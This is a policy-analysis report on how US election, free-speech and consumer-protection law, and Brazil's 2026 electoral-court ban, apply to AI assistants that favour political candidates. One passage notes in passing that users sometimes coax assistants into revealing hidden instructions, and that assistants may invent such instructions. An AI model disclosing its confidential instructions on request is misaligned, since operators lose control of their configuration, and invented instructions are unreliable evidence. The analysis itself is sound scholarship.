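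The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft A* (2025) sets out the usual test for the press exemption. The commissioners first ask whether an organisation is a media body, meaning one that regularly produces news stories, commentary or editorials. They then check that no party, political committee or candidate owns or controls it, and that it is acting in its press function. To judge the last point, they mainly consider whether the material is available to the general public and resembles what the organisation normally puts out. A media body keeps the exemption even if its coverage is one-sided or it expressly tells people to vote for a candidate.

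The ownership condition rules out a chatbot run by a campaign or a super PAC, such as Dean.Bot. It would not rule out Grok, since Elon Musk is not a candidate. The condition would have been a problem for Forbes magazine in 1996 and 2000, when its editor-in-chief, Steve Forbes, ran for president.

The Supreme Court applied the "normal output" condition in 1986, in a case about an anti-abortion group's newsletter. It held that the exemption did not cover a special election edition, which the group had produced with different staff and sent to about 20 times as many people as usual. If an AI company's executive bypassed the usual team in October to add a line about Smith to the system prompt, that would look a little like the special edition. But the answers would still go to the same users in the same format, so the company could argue that nothing about its output had changed.

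The exemption would be most valuable to a company that had an arrangement with a campaign. In *Advisory Opinion 2019-05* (2019), the FEC let System73, a video-streaming company, show campaign rallies live without charging the campaigns. The commissioners treated System73 as a media body because it already ran two channels, on business and sport, and they treated the free streaming as a form of guest commentary. If OpenAI were also a media body, it might be able to publish Smith's own account of her record in ChatGPT for free, although System73 had promised to serve all parties. OpenAI also would not have to report the cost of answers containing "vote for Smith". Even a foreign company such as DeepSeek could try to use the exemption, because the ownership condition mentions only parties, committees and candidates.

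### The commissioners who would have exempted Twitter

All six commissioners agreed in 2021 that Twitter had not broken the law by blocking links to the New York Post's laptop stories. Three of them thought the press exemption protected Twitter.

Sean Cooksey was not convinced that Twitter had acted for business reasons. In his *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, he wrote that the evidence did not show whether the company was enforcing a neutral policy or helping one candidate. He thought the motive made no difference because Twitter's main business was creating and distributing media content under its own editorial rules, which he considered permissible "even if done with a political motive or bias".

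Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor accepted the commercial explanation and added two grounds, the press exemption and the First Amendment's Press Clause. They pointed out that 15% of American adults, or nearly 39 million people, regularly got news on Twitter, and compared Twitter's decision about the links to The New York Times deciding what is "fit to print". They thought the Press Clause would probably protect Twitter even without the exemption. In their view, "the press" originally meant the printing press, so the clause covers anyone who uses technology to publish, not only journalists.

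The figure of 39 million is weak evidence that Twitter produced news, since people also get news from newsstands, which only sell it. Cooksey's argument that the company set and enforced editorial rules is better, and an AI company would be more likely to borrow it.

The FEC did not adopt these grounds, because it needs four votes to adopt a legal analysis and only three commissioners supported them. The commissioners approved the analysis based on commercial purpose by 5–1, according to the FEC's *MUR #7821* case page. A commissioner's separate statement explains that commissioner's vote but does not bind the others.

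The commissioners also avoided the issue in a companion case. Matt Gaetz, then a Republican congressman, complained about fact-check links that Twitter had added to two of Donald Trump's tweets about postal voting. Twitter invoked both the press exemption and the First Amendment, but the FEC applied the same coordination test as it did to Twitter's later labels, and added that the links did not expressly urge a vote. Cooksey again wanted to rely on the press exemption alone, as he explained in a second statement (2021).

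The same three commissioners tried again in 2024 in the case about the former intelligence officials' public letter on the laptop, but were still one vote short. Cooksey and colleagues argued that the press exemption protected the letter because its organiser had written it for publication in news outlets such as Politico, and that the Press Clause would protect it even if the exemption did not. Cooksey resigned in January 2025, and Dickerson's departure that April left the agency without a quorum, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Media Update 5/2* (2025).

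### What the FEC decided in 2025

In February 2025, shortly before Dickerson left, the FEC's commissioners unanimously dismissed complaints that biased coverage by National Public Radio and The Washington Post had violated FECA (MURs 8328, 8342 and 8343). They did so because pursuing the complaints would have been a poor use of the agency's resources.

In a statement on 28 April, Trainor and Dickerson went much further. They argued that the Post may support or oppose candidates because everyone has that right, not because it is a newspaper. If campaign-finance rules would burden the Post too heavily, they asked, "how much more so for the rest of us?" They predicted that the press exemption would eventually cover all Americans.

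That would settle the question for AI companies, but it would also undo much of FECA. An oil company could print leaflets telling people to vote for Smith and report nothing. Trainor and Dickerson themselves acknowledged, with regret, that the Supreme Court has upheld restrictions on ordinary speakers that it would not allow for the press.

In the other dispute, the Government Accountability Institute, a non-profit that investigates political corruption, asked whether the exemption covered its books, articles, podcasts and broadcast appearances. In the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2025-04* (2025), issued on 23 April, the commissioners said that it did, but no explanation of why received four votes. In the earlier blue-tick case, all six commissioners also cleared Twitter but split 3–3 on the proposed legal analysis, according to the FEC's *MUR #7832* case page.

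The two rival drafts each received two votes. Draft A applied the usual test. The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft B* (2025) called deciding case by case who deserves the exemption "a thorny endeavor" and largely skipped that analysis. Under Draft B, the institute qualified because its output plainly consisted of news, commentary or editorials and no party, committee or candidate owned or controlled it.

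The choice of draft made no difference to the institute, but it could matter a great deal to OpenAI. Under Draft A, the company would have to show that it was a media body, while under Draft B it could instead argue that ChatGPT's comparison of two Senate candidates is commentary and that no campaign owns OpenAI. Neither draft is law, and only someone whose activity is materially the same as the institute's may rely on the final opinion.

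### Is an assistant part of the press?

An AI company's best precedent is the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2016-01* (2016). The company Ethiq planned an app that would send users political news, chosen partly by an algorithm based on their answers to a survey, so two users might receive different stories. The commissioners compared this to the personal recommendations on The New York Times's website and held that Ethiq qualified for the press exemption. They noted that the regulations were meant to cover "existing and developing technology".

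ChatGPT also summarises the news and adapts it to the person asking. Anyone can use it, and its answers about Smith look much like its answers about everything else. A newspaper may endorse Smith for openly partisan reasons, so OpenAI could fairly ask why it must prove a commercial purpose when ChatGPT discusses her.

But the commissioners relied on the facts that Ethiq hired journalists and kept editorial control over what they wrote, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the voter does. News was also Ethiq's regular output, while people use ChatGPT to write code, plan meals and draft letters. The statute's phrase "periodical publication" suggests something issued to the public at intervals, which a private reply is not. And if answering questions about the news were enough, a bank with a customer-service chatbot that did so might qualify as press, and the ban on corporate contributions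 would be easy to evade.

The FEC had considered something closer to voting advice a few months earlier. *Advisory Opinion 2015-12* (2015) allowed Ethiq to score candidates in its app by how well they matched a user's views, and to list the reasons for each score. The commissioners compared the app to a voter guide and did not use the press exemption. Ethiq had nothing to report because it promised not to tell anyone how to vote.

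A general-purpose assistant as a whole probably does not qualify for the press exemption, but a newspaper's own chatbot that answers from the paper's reporting probably does. An AI company that employs editors to produce a daily news summary would have a decent argument that the summary qualifies, but a weaker one for the assistant's answer when a user asks whom to vote for.

### Are an assistant's answers speech?

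A company that does not qualify for the press exemption still has First Amendment rights. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court repeated that the press has no constitutional privilege beyond that of other speakers. The courts have not settled whether text generated by a language model is anyone's speech.

The most helpful early case for AI companies is *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). Pro-democracy activists in New York sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for leaving their work out of its US search results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, reasoning that choosing which political material to show is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that the government could not penalise Baidu for it. This judgement was easier to see because the activists themselves alleged that Baidu had deliberately excluded them because of their politics.

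In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated feeds such as Facebook's as expressive when the company applies its own content standards. The court did not decide whether this also holds for a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a company's owners hand decisions to an AI tool.

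A federal judge in Florida faced a similar problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

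Later cases have not resolved the issue. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is highly critical of the decision, reports that in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protected companies when they blocked speech but not when they recommended it. If other courts applied that distinction to assistants, Claude's initial refusal to advise Mia Taylor would be better protected than the recommendation it then gave her. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a Florida case in which the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman.

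Political advice has a stronger claim to protection than Character.AI's conversations with a child or help with planning an attack, because it is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. Voters also have their own interest in asking about candidates and getting answers. A judge who doubted that a language model's output counts as speech might still hesitate to let a state dictate its answers to voters about the governor.

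These precedents are awkward for election law because the more deliberately a company steers voters, the more its answers look like its own speech. If Musk ordered xAI to make Grok recommend Smith, he would be making much the same choice as a newspaper owner who endorses her. An unintended skew expresses nobody's opinion, so the company has a weaker claim to protection as a speaker, but FECA gives the FEC nothing to enforce in that case.

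### The argument over regulating answers

Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold AI companies accountable for the harm their products cause. Steering voters is less visible than most harms because it is spread across millions of private conversations. Users may not realise it is happening, and the other candidate has no public statement to reply to, as she would with a newspaper endorsement. Free-speech doctrine usually relies on critics to correct bad speech, which works only if they can find it.

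Civil-liberties groups worry more about letting the government correct AI answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what an assistant may say. FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief in the *Garcia* litigation, makes a similar case in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* for the engineers who build chatbots and the people who use them, comparing their work to that of writers and directors. It warns that without that protection, officials could order the answers they prefer, and cites a Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate OpenAI over an unflattering answer about Trump.

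Enforcement would also be intrusive. Dickerson and Trainor warned in the Twitter case that with billions of pieces of content, "even well-meaning observers may see political intent where there is none". They expected any investigation of political bias to be either incomplete or extremely invasive. Investigating an assistant could be even more invasive, because the evidence would include private conversations in which people describe their politics.

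This is a powerful objection to a government agency judging whether answers are fair, but a much weaker one to a rule about payments. To find out whether Smith's campaign bought favourable answers, the FEC would need a contract and some emails, and nobody would have to decide what a fair answer about Smith is.

### Bans, spending limits and disclosure

A ban on favouring candidates would be the hardest rule to defend. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Cooksey, defending Twitter, quoted the decision's statement that editorial judgement is protected "whether fair or unfair". In *Moody*, Kagan likewise wrote that a state may not rebalance private speech to correct what it sees as bias.

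Federal law requires a broadcaster that gives one candidate airtime to offer opponents an equal opportunity, but that rule would probably give supporters of a ban little help. The Supreme Court has justified special rules for broadcasters largely by the scarcity of radio frequencies, and in 1997 it refused to extend that reasoning to the internet. A ban would have a better chance if courts accepted the doubts in *Garcia* and treated answers as a product's behaviour. Even then, users could assert their own right to receive political information.

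Whether Congress can limit spending depends on whether a campaign is involved. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court has let Congress limit contributions but not independent spending, because it sees a serious risk of corruption only in contributions. *Citizens United* extended that protection to companies, so Congress could not cap what Anthropic spends on its own to make Claude recommend Smith, but it can still forbid Anthropic to provide that service as a gift to her campaign. *NRSC v. FEC* made this ban less secure. However, the court still accepts the risk of corruption as a reason for limits, and a secret favour from a company to a candidate who will vote on AI legislation is a good example of that risk.

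Disclosure rules are the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld the requirements to report electioneering communications and name their sponsor, although the majority also allowed corporations to pay for them. Such rules let a company keep the answer it prefers while helping voters judge it.

In 2022, in the Florida case that later became *Moody*, an appeals court blocked the parts of a state law that stopped large platforms from banning candidates or changing the prominence of posts about them, but it left a disclosure rule in force. That rule required a platform to tell candidates about any free advertising it had deliberately given them, which the law called an in-kind contribution. The Supreme Court later set the decision aside because the lower courts had not examined the law's full range of uses, so the ruling is only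 a guide.

A disclosure rule can still violate the First Amendment. In 2019 another appeals court barred Maryland from making newspapers publish details of the political advertisements on their websites, partly because the burden fell on the publisher and not the advertiser. In 2024 a third court blocked a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

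Requiring Smith's campaign to report what it paid for sponsored answers would therefore be fairly safe in court, as would requiring a label on those answers. Requiring Anthropic to state how biased Claude is would invite the objection that succeeded in California. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a law requiring companies to publish their hidden instructions about candidates, because the text of an instruction is a fact but is also an assistant's closest equivalent to an editor's private notes.

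## Who can act against a biased assistant in the United States, and what stands in the way?

The FEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general all have some power to act against a biased AI assistant, but they face serious obstacles. The FEC needs evidence of an electoral purpose, and in May 2025 it lost the quorum required to open an investigation. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has proposed treating hidden ideological steering as deception, whether or not anyone meant to influence an election. That approach would cover more cases, but it could let officials from one party decide what counts as a neutral answer.

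### How a complaint moves through the FEC

Suppose Jones, who is running against Smith for the Senate, thinks ChatGPT favours Smith. She or anyone else can send the FEC a complaint, signed and sworn before a notary. OpenAI then gets a copy and 15 days to reply. The FEC's lawyers read both sides and recommend whether the commissioners should find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law.

That finding requires the votes of four commissioners, after which the FEC can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The written standard is fairly low, since the evidence only has to justify an investigation without proving a violation.

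To go further, the commissioners need another four votes to find "probable cause". They must then spend at least 30 days trying to reach a settlement, which usually includes a civil penalty. If the talks fail, the FEC can't impose a penalty by itself in a case like this, but another four votes allow it to sue in federal court, where a judge decides whether the company broke the law.

If the commissioners dismiss her complaint, Jones has 60 days to ask a federal court in Washington to review the decision. The judge would decide only whether the dismissal was "contrary to law", for instance because the commissioners had misread FECA, and not whether OpenAI had illegally helped Smith. If Jones won, the FEC would have 30 days to correct its mistake. She could sue OpenAI herself only if the FEC failed to correct it.

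Many complainants never get a court to review their case. They must show that the alleged violation harmed them, often by depriving them of information that FECA requires someone to disclose. FEC commissioners can also dismiss a case as a poor use of resources, as they did with the complaints about National Public Radio and The Washington Post. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that judges cannot review such dismissals, and campaign-finance reformers have contested the ruling since. Even a complainant who wins in court may wait years. The dispute over Correct the Record was still unresolved more than eight years after the Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint.

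### Why test results are rarely enough

Suppose Jones attaches 5,000 test conversations in which ChatGPT favoured Smith more often than chance could explain. Like the Gmail study, they would show a skew but not its cause. OpenAI could reply with a sworn statement that it built ChatGPT to attract customers, the kind of explanation that commissioners accepted from Google.

Jones can't test that statement because a complainant has no right to see the company's documents. The FEC normally demands them only after it votes that there is reason to believe a violation occurred, and Jones needs internal evidence to win that vote.

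An employee could break this circle by leaking an instruction about Smith. An audit with access to the company's controls might also break it. Users sometimes get an assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, but an assistant can also invent instructions, so a commissioner would want confirmation.

An arrangement with a campaign should be easier to expose than deliberate tuning by a company acting alone. It leaves records in two organisations, and people in either one may talk. Smith's campaign must also report its payments, so Jones could check its filings for the AI company's name. If an executive tunes the assistant without telling the campaign, there may be nothing to find outside the company.

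The Department of Justice can prosecute knowing and wilful violations of FECA without waiting for the FEC, and a grand jury can demand documents. But prosecutors would have to prove that the people involved knew they were breaking the law, which would be difficult while lawyers disagree about whether FECA covers an assistant's answers.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

Since 1 May 2025, the FEC hasn't had the four members it needs to take these votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission* (2025) lists four vacancies that year, one of them disputed. Besides Cooksey and Dickerson, the agency lost Ellen Weintraub, whom President Trump fired in February, and Trey Trainor, who resigned in the autumn to run for Congress. That left two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

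The Federal Election Commission (FEC) may soon regain its quorum. Trump nominated two Republicans to it, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and a Senate committee approved them along party lines on 1 December, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The full Senate scheduled its vote for 7 December, in a package of more than 100 nominees. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought the Senate would probably confirm both.

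With Stow and Woodson, the FEC would have four members, two from each party. Every decision to investigate would then have to be unanimous. A single commissioner could block a case about an AI assistant by voting no, abstaining or withdrawing because of a conflict of interest.

The FEC would also start with a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. A complaint about the 2026 midterms wouldn't reach that limit until 2031, but evidence about an AI assistant can disappear much sooner because companies replace models and rewrite instructions within months. The agency also lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through staff departures in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its own estimate, reported by Greenwood.

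People still file complaints. According to the FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), its lawyers still accept them and recommend whether to find reason to believe a violation occurred, but the commissioners cannot resolve them. In one case, a political committee accused the Senate campaign of Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan Democrat, of failing to report hundreds of thousands of dollars in Facebook advertising. Meta's public records showed that the campaign had spent about $700,000 in three months, while the campaign's report listed $100,000 in digital advertising. Piper, in *FEC Dispute*, wrote that the FEC was unlikely to resolve the complaint because it had too few commissioners. A case about an AI assistant would be even harder, because there is no public record of chatbot answers like Meta's advertising library.

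The lack of a quorum hurts cautious companies too. Weintraub told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), that people who want to follow the law can't get proper guidance. For example, an AI company planning to let all campaigns report errors about their candidates could not get an advisory opinion on whether the plan was legal.

FECA gives complainants another route when the FEC cannot act. If the agency fails to act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can sue it over the delay, and might eventually win the right to sue the company directly. In a lawsuit about door-to-door canvassing, the Republican National Committee (2026) argued that the FEC could not defend itself without a quorum, because the decision to do so also takes four votes, but the FEC said it planned to appear. Jones might therefore face a weak opponent in the lawsuit over the delay. But a judge could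 decide that an agency without a quorum had a good excuse for not acting in time.

### Has anyone complained about an assistant's answers?

It isn't clear whether anyone has filed an FEC complaint about an assistant's answers. The agency must keep pending complaints confidential, and it has been unable to resolve enforcement matters since it lost its quorum. A complaint could therefore be waiting without the public knowing, unless the complainant publicised it.

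In a July 2026 letter (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026), Reps. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, urged the FEC, the Department of Justice and two security agencies to monitor AI threats to the midterms and to ask AI companies how they tested for political bias. They cited research that had rated 13% of AI models' answers to voters' questions as biased. The letter did not accuse any company of making an illegal contribution, and it wasn't a sworn complaint, so it did not require the FEC to open a case. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), an October article about the FEC's inability to enforce the law, opened with this request.

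In a May letter to AI companies, Lawler and Gottheimer asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about federal candidates and would publish the results before November (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). According to their July letter, the companies acknowledged that voluntary safeguards had limits.

In an earlier request to the FEC, Democratic lawmakers objected to Grok's lack of limits on misleading images of public figures, not to any advice it gave voters. Reason's *These Democrats Want the FEC To Crack Down on Elon Musk's Grok* reports that they wrote after Trump shared fake pictures of Taylor Swift fans endorsing him.

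### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a different approach. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decisions.

The proposed policy statement applies this test to what companies have led users to expect. AI companies advertise their assistants as tools that try to give good, accurate answers. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the FTC cites, including descriptions of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". If a company secretly designs its assistant to pursue an ideological aim instead, the FTC thinks the company may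 be deceiving users.

The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices". Ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology, usually called hallucinations, would not count. A company could also avoid liability by telling users what the assistant was designed to do. However, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough. The company would have to change what users actually expected.

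In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applied to state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, and the proposal responds mainly to that order rather than to concerns about elections. Much of it therefore concerns a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC thinks this law could push companies to secretly distort their models' outputs. But the same reasoning would also cover an assistant whose maker had secretly told it to praise Smith.

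The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 (FTC, 2026). The agency normally has five members, but Trump had fired its two Democrats in March 2025. The official notice, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), followed on 7 July and invited comments until the end of the month.

The FTC's policy statement still appears to be only a proposal. The last entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) shows the FTC processing the comments after the deadline. Adopting the statement would not create new legal duties. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. An agency uses them to tell companies how it reads a law it can already enforce.

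The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had used similar reasoning before the proposal. In 2025 he warned Google's parent company, Alphabet, that it might be deceiving consumers if Gmail's spam filter treated similar Republican and Democratic emails differently. The FEC had cleared the filter two years earlier because Google appeared to have business reasons for it. Those reasons might not help Google at the FTC if users reasonably expected a filter that ignored politics.

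### How consumer law and election law would treat the four cases

The FTC's theory would produce quite different results from FECA. It has not been tested in elections, so the right-hand column of the table is a prediction.

| Case | Under FECA | Under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended skew | Neither a contribution nor an expenditure | Probably not deceptive, unless the company makes false claims about its assistant's neutrality |
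| Deliberate tuning by the company | Legal for a US company acting alone, though it may have to report express advocacy | Deceptive if the company hides it and users reasonably expect otherwise |
| Arrangement with a campaign | A free, secret favour is probably an illegal contribution; a campaign may pay the normal price and report it | Deceptive if users are not told, even if the campaign paid full price |
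| Chatbot run by a campaign or advocacy group | Legal, with reporting duties | Mostly out of reach, because the FTC regulates business, not campaigning |

Deliberate tuning best shows how the FEC's concerns differ from the FTC's. Suppose a company makes its assistant favour Smith because its largest customers like her. The company could tell the FEC that it acted for commercial reasons. That defence would not satisfy the FTC, which would ask whether the company had misled users. But if the company openly sold the product as an assistant for Smith's supporters, the FTC would have little to object to.

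The FTC's theory still depends partly on intent, because it concerns what the company designed its assistant to do. Most evidence of that intent is inside the company, as in an FEC case. The FTC has a big advantage, though, because it can demand information before deciding whether anyone probably broke the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their child-safety practices, according to PPC Land. It could send a similar order asking for every instruction that mentioned a candidate.

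A company's promises about its assistant could violate Section 5 even if the skew was unintended, because deception does not generally require proof of intent to mislead. If a company advertised that its assistant treated all parties equally after its own tests had shown otherwise, the claim would be false whatever had caused the skew. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and points to earlier cases about companies' claims about such products. The FTC would find it easiest to start with a specific promise that can be tested.

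Jones might still find the remedy disappointing. Neither the FTC nor a court could rerun the election, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception offence. It would more likely get an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, with penalties if the company disobeyed.

### Objections to the FTC proposal

Critics disagree with the FTC about what companies have promised users. A company that advertises an accurate assistant has not necessarily promised an assistant without values. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that nobody can build a model without making value choices. For example, accuracy alone does not determine which of a candidate's policies an assistant should mention first. Free Press (2026), a media-reform group, pointed out that the FTC's earlier AI cases concerned deceptive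 marketing claims, and argued that the agency cannot judge whether a model's outputs are true.

Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that words such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are too vague. Companies could also argue that designing a model involves protected editorial choices, and that requiring them to describe its aims in the government's terms would be compelled speech. The FTC would probably reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. That argument is strong if a company has lied about accepting money from campaigns, but much weaker if the supposed lie is a general promise to be helpful and accurate and the evidence is a response from the assistant that a commissioner considers slanted.

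Lawler and Gottheimer also objected, although they had asked for neutral chatbots a month earlier. In an August letter, they warned that the policy could discourage companies from preventing discrimination (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Lawler Urge FTC to Protect Anti-Discrimination Safeguards in AI*, 2026). A company might, for example, stop correcting a model that recommended worse loan terms for Black-owned businesses. Lawler and Gottheimer asked the FTC to state explicitly that good-faith measures to prevent discrimination are never deceptive.

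Correcting a political skew could raise the same difficulty. If Anthropic adjusted Claude because it mentioned Democrats' policies more often than Republicans', it would be changing the model's outputs to meet a standard of fairness. The FTC would presumably accept this if users expected even-handed answers. But a company that made the correction quietly could not be sure the FTC would, particularly if the new answers displeased the party in power.

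Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists changes made in response to political or public pressure among the FTC's examples of possible deception. If a senator persuaded an AI company to make its assistant describe her more favorably, and the company did not tell users, the company could be the one breaking the law.

### Missouri's letters about President Trump

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection laws, so they can act even when the FEC and FTC do not. Most are elected politicians who belong to a party.

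In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft about how chatbots answered when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. ChatGPT had placed Trump last. Bailey called this "objectively" wrong and threatened to investigate OpenAI for misleading consumers. According to FIRE, he cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives.

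Those facts support a higher ranking, but they don't make a lower one false, because people who agree on everything Trump did can still disagree about how to weigh it. One ranking also isn't evidence of steering, and this one had no clear connection to an election. Bailey could use consumer law because it let him avoid the question of electoral purpose.

No lawsuit followed, but FIRE argues that the threat alone probably put considerable pressure on OpenAI. A company may find it cheaper to change an answer than to hand over documents and pay lawyers. FIRE notes that Missouri, represented by Bailey, had previously sued the Biden administration for pressing social networks to remove posts about Covid-19. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An AI company could rely on that decision,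 but only if it were willing to fight a regulator in public.

FIRE wants a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation, and it wants similar reforms in the states. Such a law wouldn't stop an attorney general from writing another letter like Bailey's, but voters would know if an answer changed after one arrived.

### Laws on bots that hide what they are

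Some states regulate whether people disclose that they are using a bot. California's 2018 law, in force since July 2019, is the most relevant to elections. As passed, it bans using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Users can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the bot is a bot.

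The law fits a campaign that creates hundreds of fake volunteers, each run by a language model, to argue with voters on social media. It hardly affects ChatGPT or Claude, because their users know they are talking to software. The law does not require neutrality either, so a chatbot like Dean.Bot could urge people to vote for its candidate if it clearly identified itself as AI.

Other state disclosure laws cover a narrower range of activity. Maine's 2025 chatbot law, for instance, covers trade and commerce, so it probably wouldn't apply to a campaign that was only seeking votes.

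A label also may not make a bot much less persuasive. Participants in the US, Canadian and Polish experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and many still changed their stated preferences. A label can keep voters from mistaking a bot for a person, but it doesn't show who is paying for the bot or whom it favours.

### Who should judge neutrality?

Congress designed the FEC to prevent one party from using election law against the other. No more than three of its six members may belong to the same party, so getting four votes always requires some agreement between parties. The rule protects Jones and Smith equally, but it makes deadlock common. The FTC currently has no similar protection, since two commissioners were enough to approve the proposed statement and nobody from the opposition took part.

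Critics see signs of partisanship in how the FTC has used its powers. Ferguson's letter about Gmail concerned Republican emails, and in February 2026 he wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing sources and suppressed right-wing ones. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that the AI proposal repeatedly raises the possibility of companies indoctrinating users with progressive ideas. Under the FTC's theory, a company that tuned its assistant to help Republicans should be equally liable, but it might reasonably expect less attention from Ferguson.

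Conservatives also have reason to worry, because the next administration could use the same theory against them. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) warned that any right-leaning organisation calling itself "unbiased" would have to fear an FTC lawsuit. Its example was the Media Research Center, a conservative group that promises "unfiltered news". Hostile officials with access to the group's internal messages could probably find an undisclosed bias.

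Ferguson replies that the FTC is not the "speech police" but can protect consumers from material misrepresentations and omissions, according to Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026). In his letter to Apple, according to the FTC's summary, he tied possible liability to Apple's terms of service and consumers' reasonable expectations. On this view, officials do not have to decide which politics are correct, a company may favour whomever it likes if it says so, and a court can reject a weak case.

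This reply works well for specific promises but badly for implied ones. If OpenAI stated that it had never used ChatGPT's hidden instructions to make it favour a candidate, an investigator of either party could check by reading them. But if the FTC treated the word "accurate" in an advertisement as a promise of political neutrality, someone would have to decide what counted as a neutral answer about Smith, and that person might well oppose Smith.

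## What happened when Brazil banned chatbots from recommending candidates?

In March 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned AI assistants from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks. In tests over the following months, most leading assistants still ranked candidates. There is no public evidence that the court fined any company for this before the first round of voting on 4 October. Whether the companies broke the rule depends partly on what counts as ranking, which the court's resolution does not define.

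### A court that writes election rules

The TSE runs Brazil's elections, judges disputes about them and writes many of the detailed rules. Its power to write rules comes from the electoral code and a 1997 elections law, which requires it to issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year. Justice Dias Toffoli told a conference in July that this power had let Brazil respond to new technology faster than ordinary legislation could, according to a TSE bulletin (2026). Because the TSE used this power to ban chatbots from recommending candidates, elected legislators never voted on the ban.

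The TSE's seven members unanimously approved the ban on 2 March in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends the court's standing rules on campaign advertising, Resolution 23.610 of 2019. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the changes, said the ban was meant to stop algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions.

Free-expression groups were among those who had asked for such rules. A technical note by Article 19 and two other Brazilian organisations, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), calls the ban very welcome. The organisations worry that errors and unequal treatment are hard to notice when chatbots answer people in private. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians said they used chatbots as a source of information. American groups such as FIRE take almost the opposite view, and the First Amendment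 would probably rule out a similar ban in the United States.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies to online service companies ("application providers" in Brazilian law) that offer AI systems or equivalent technology. Its first clause forbids them to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. The second forbids them to give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly. Two other clauses cover sexual images of candidates and advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

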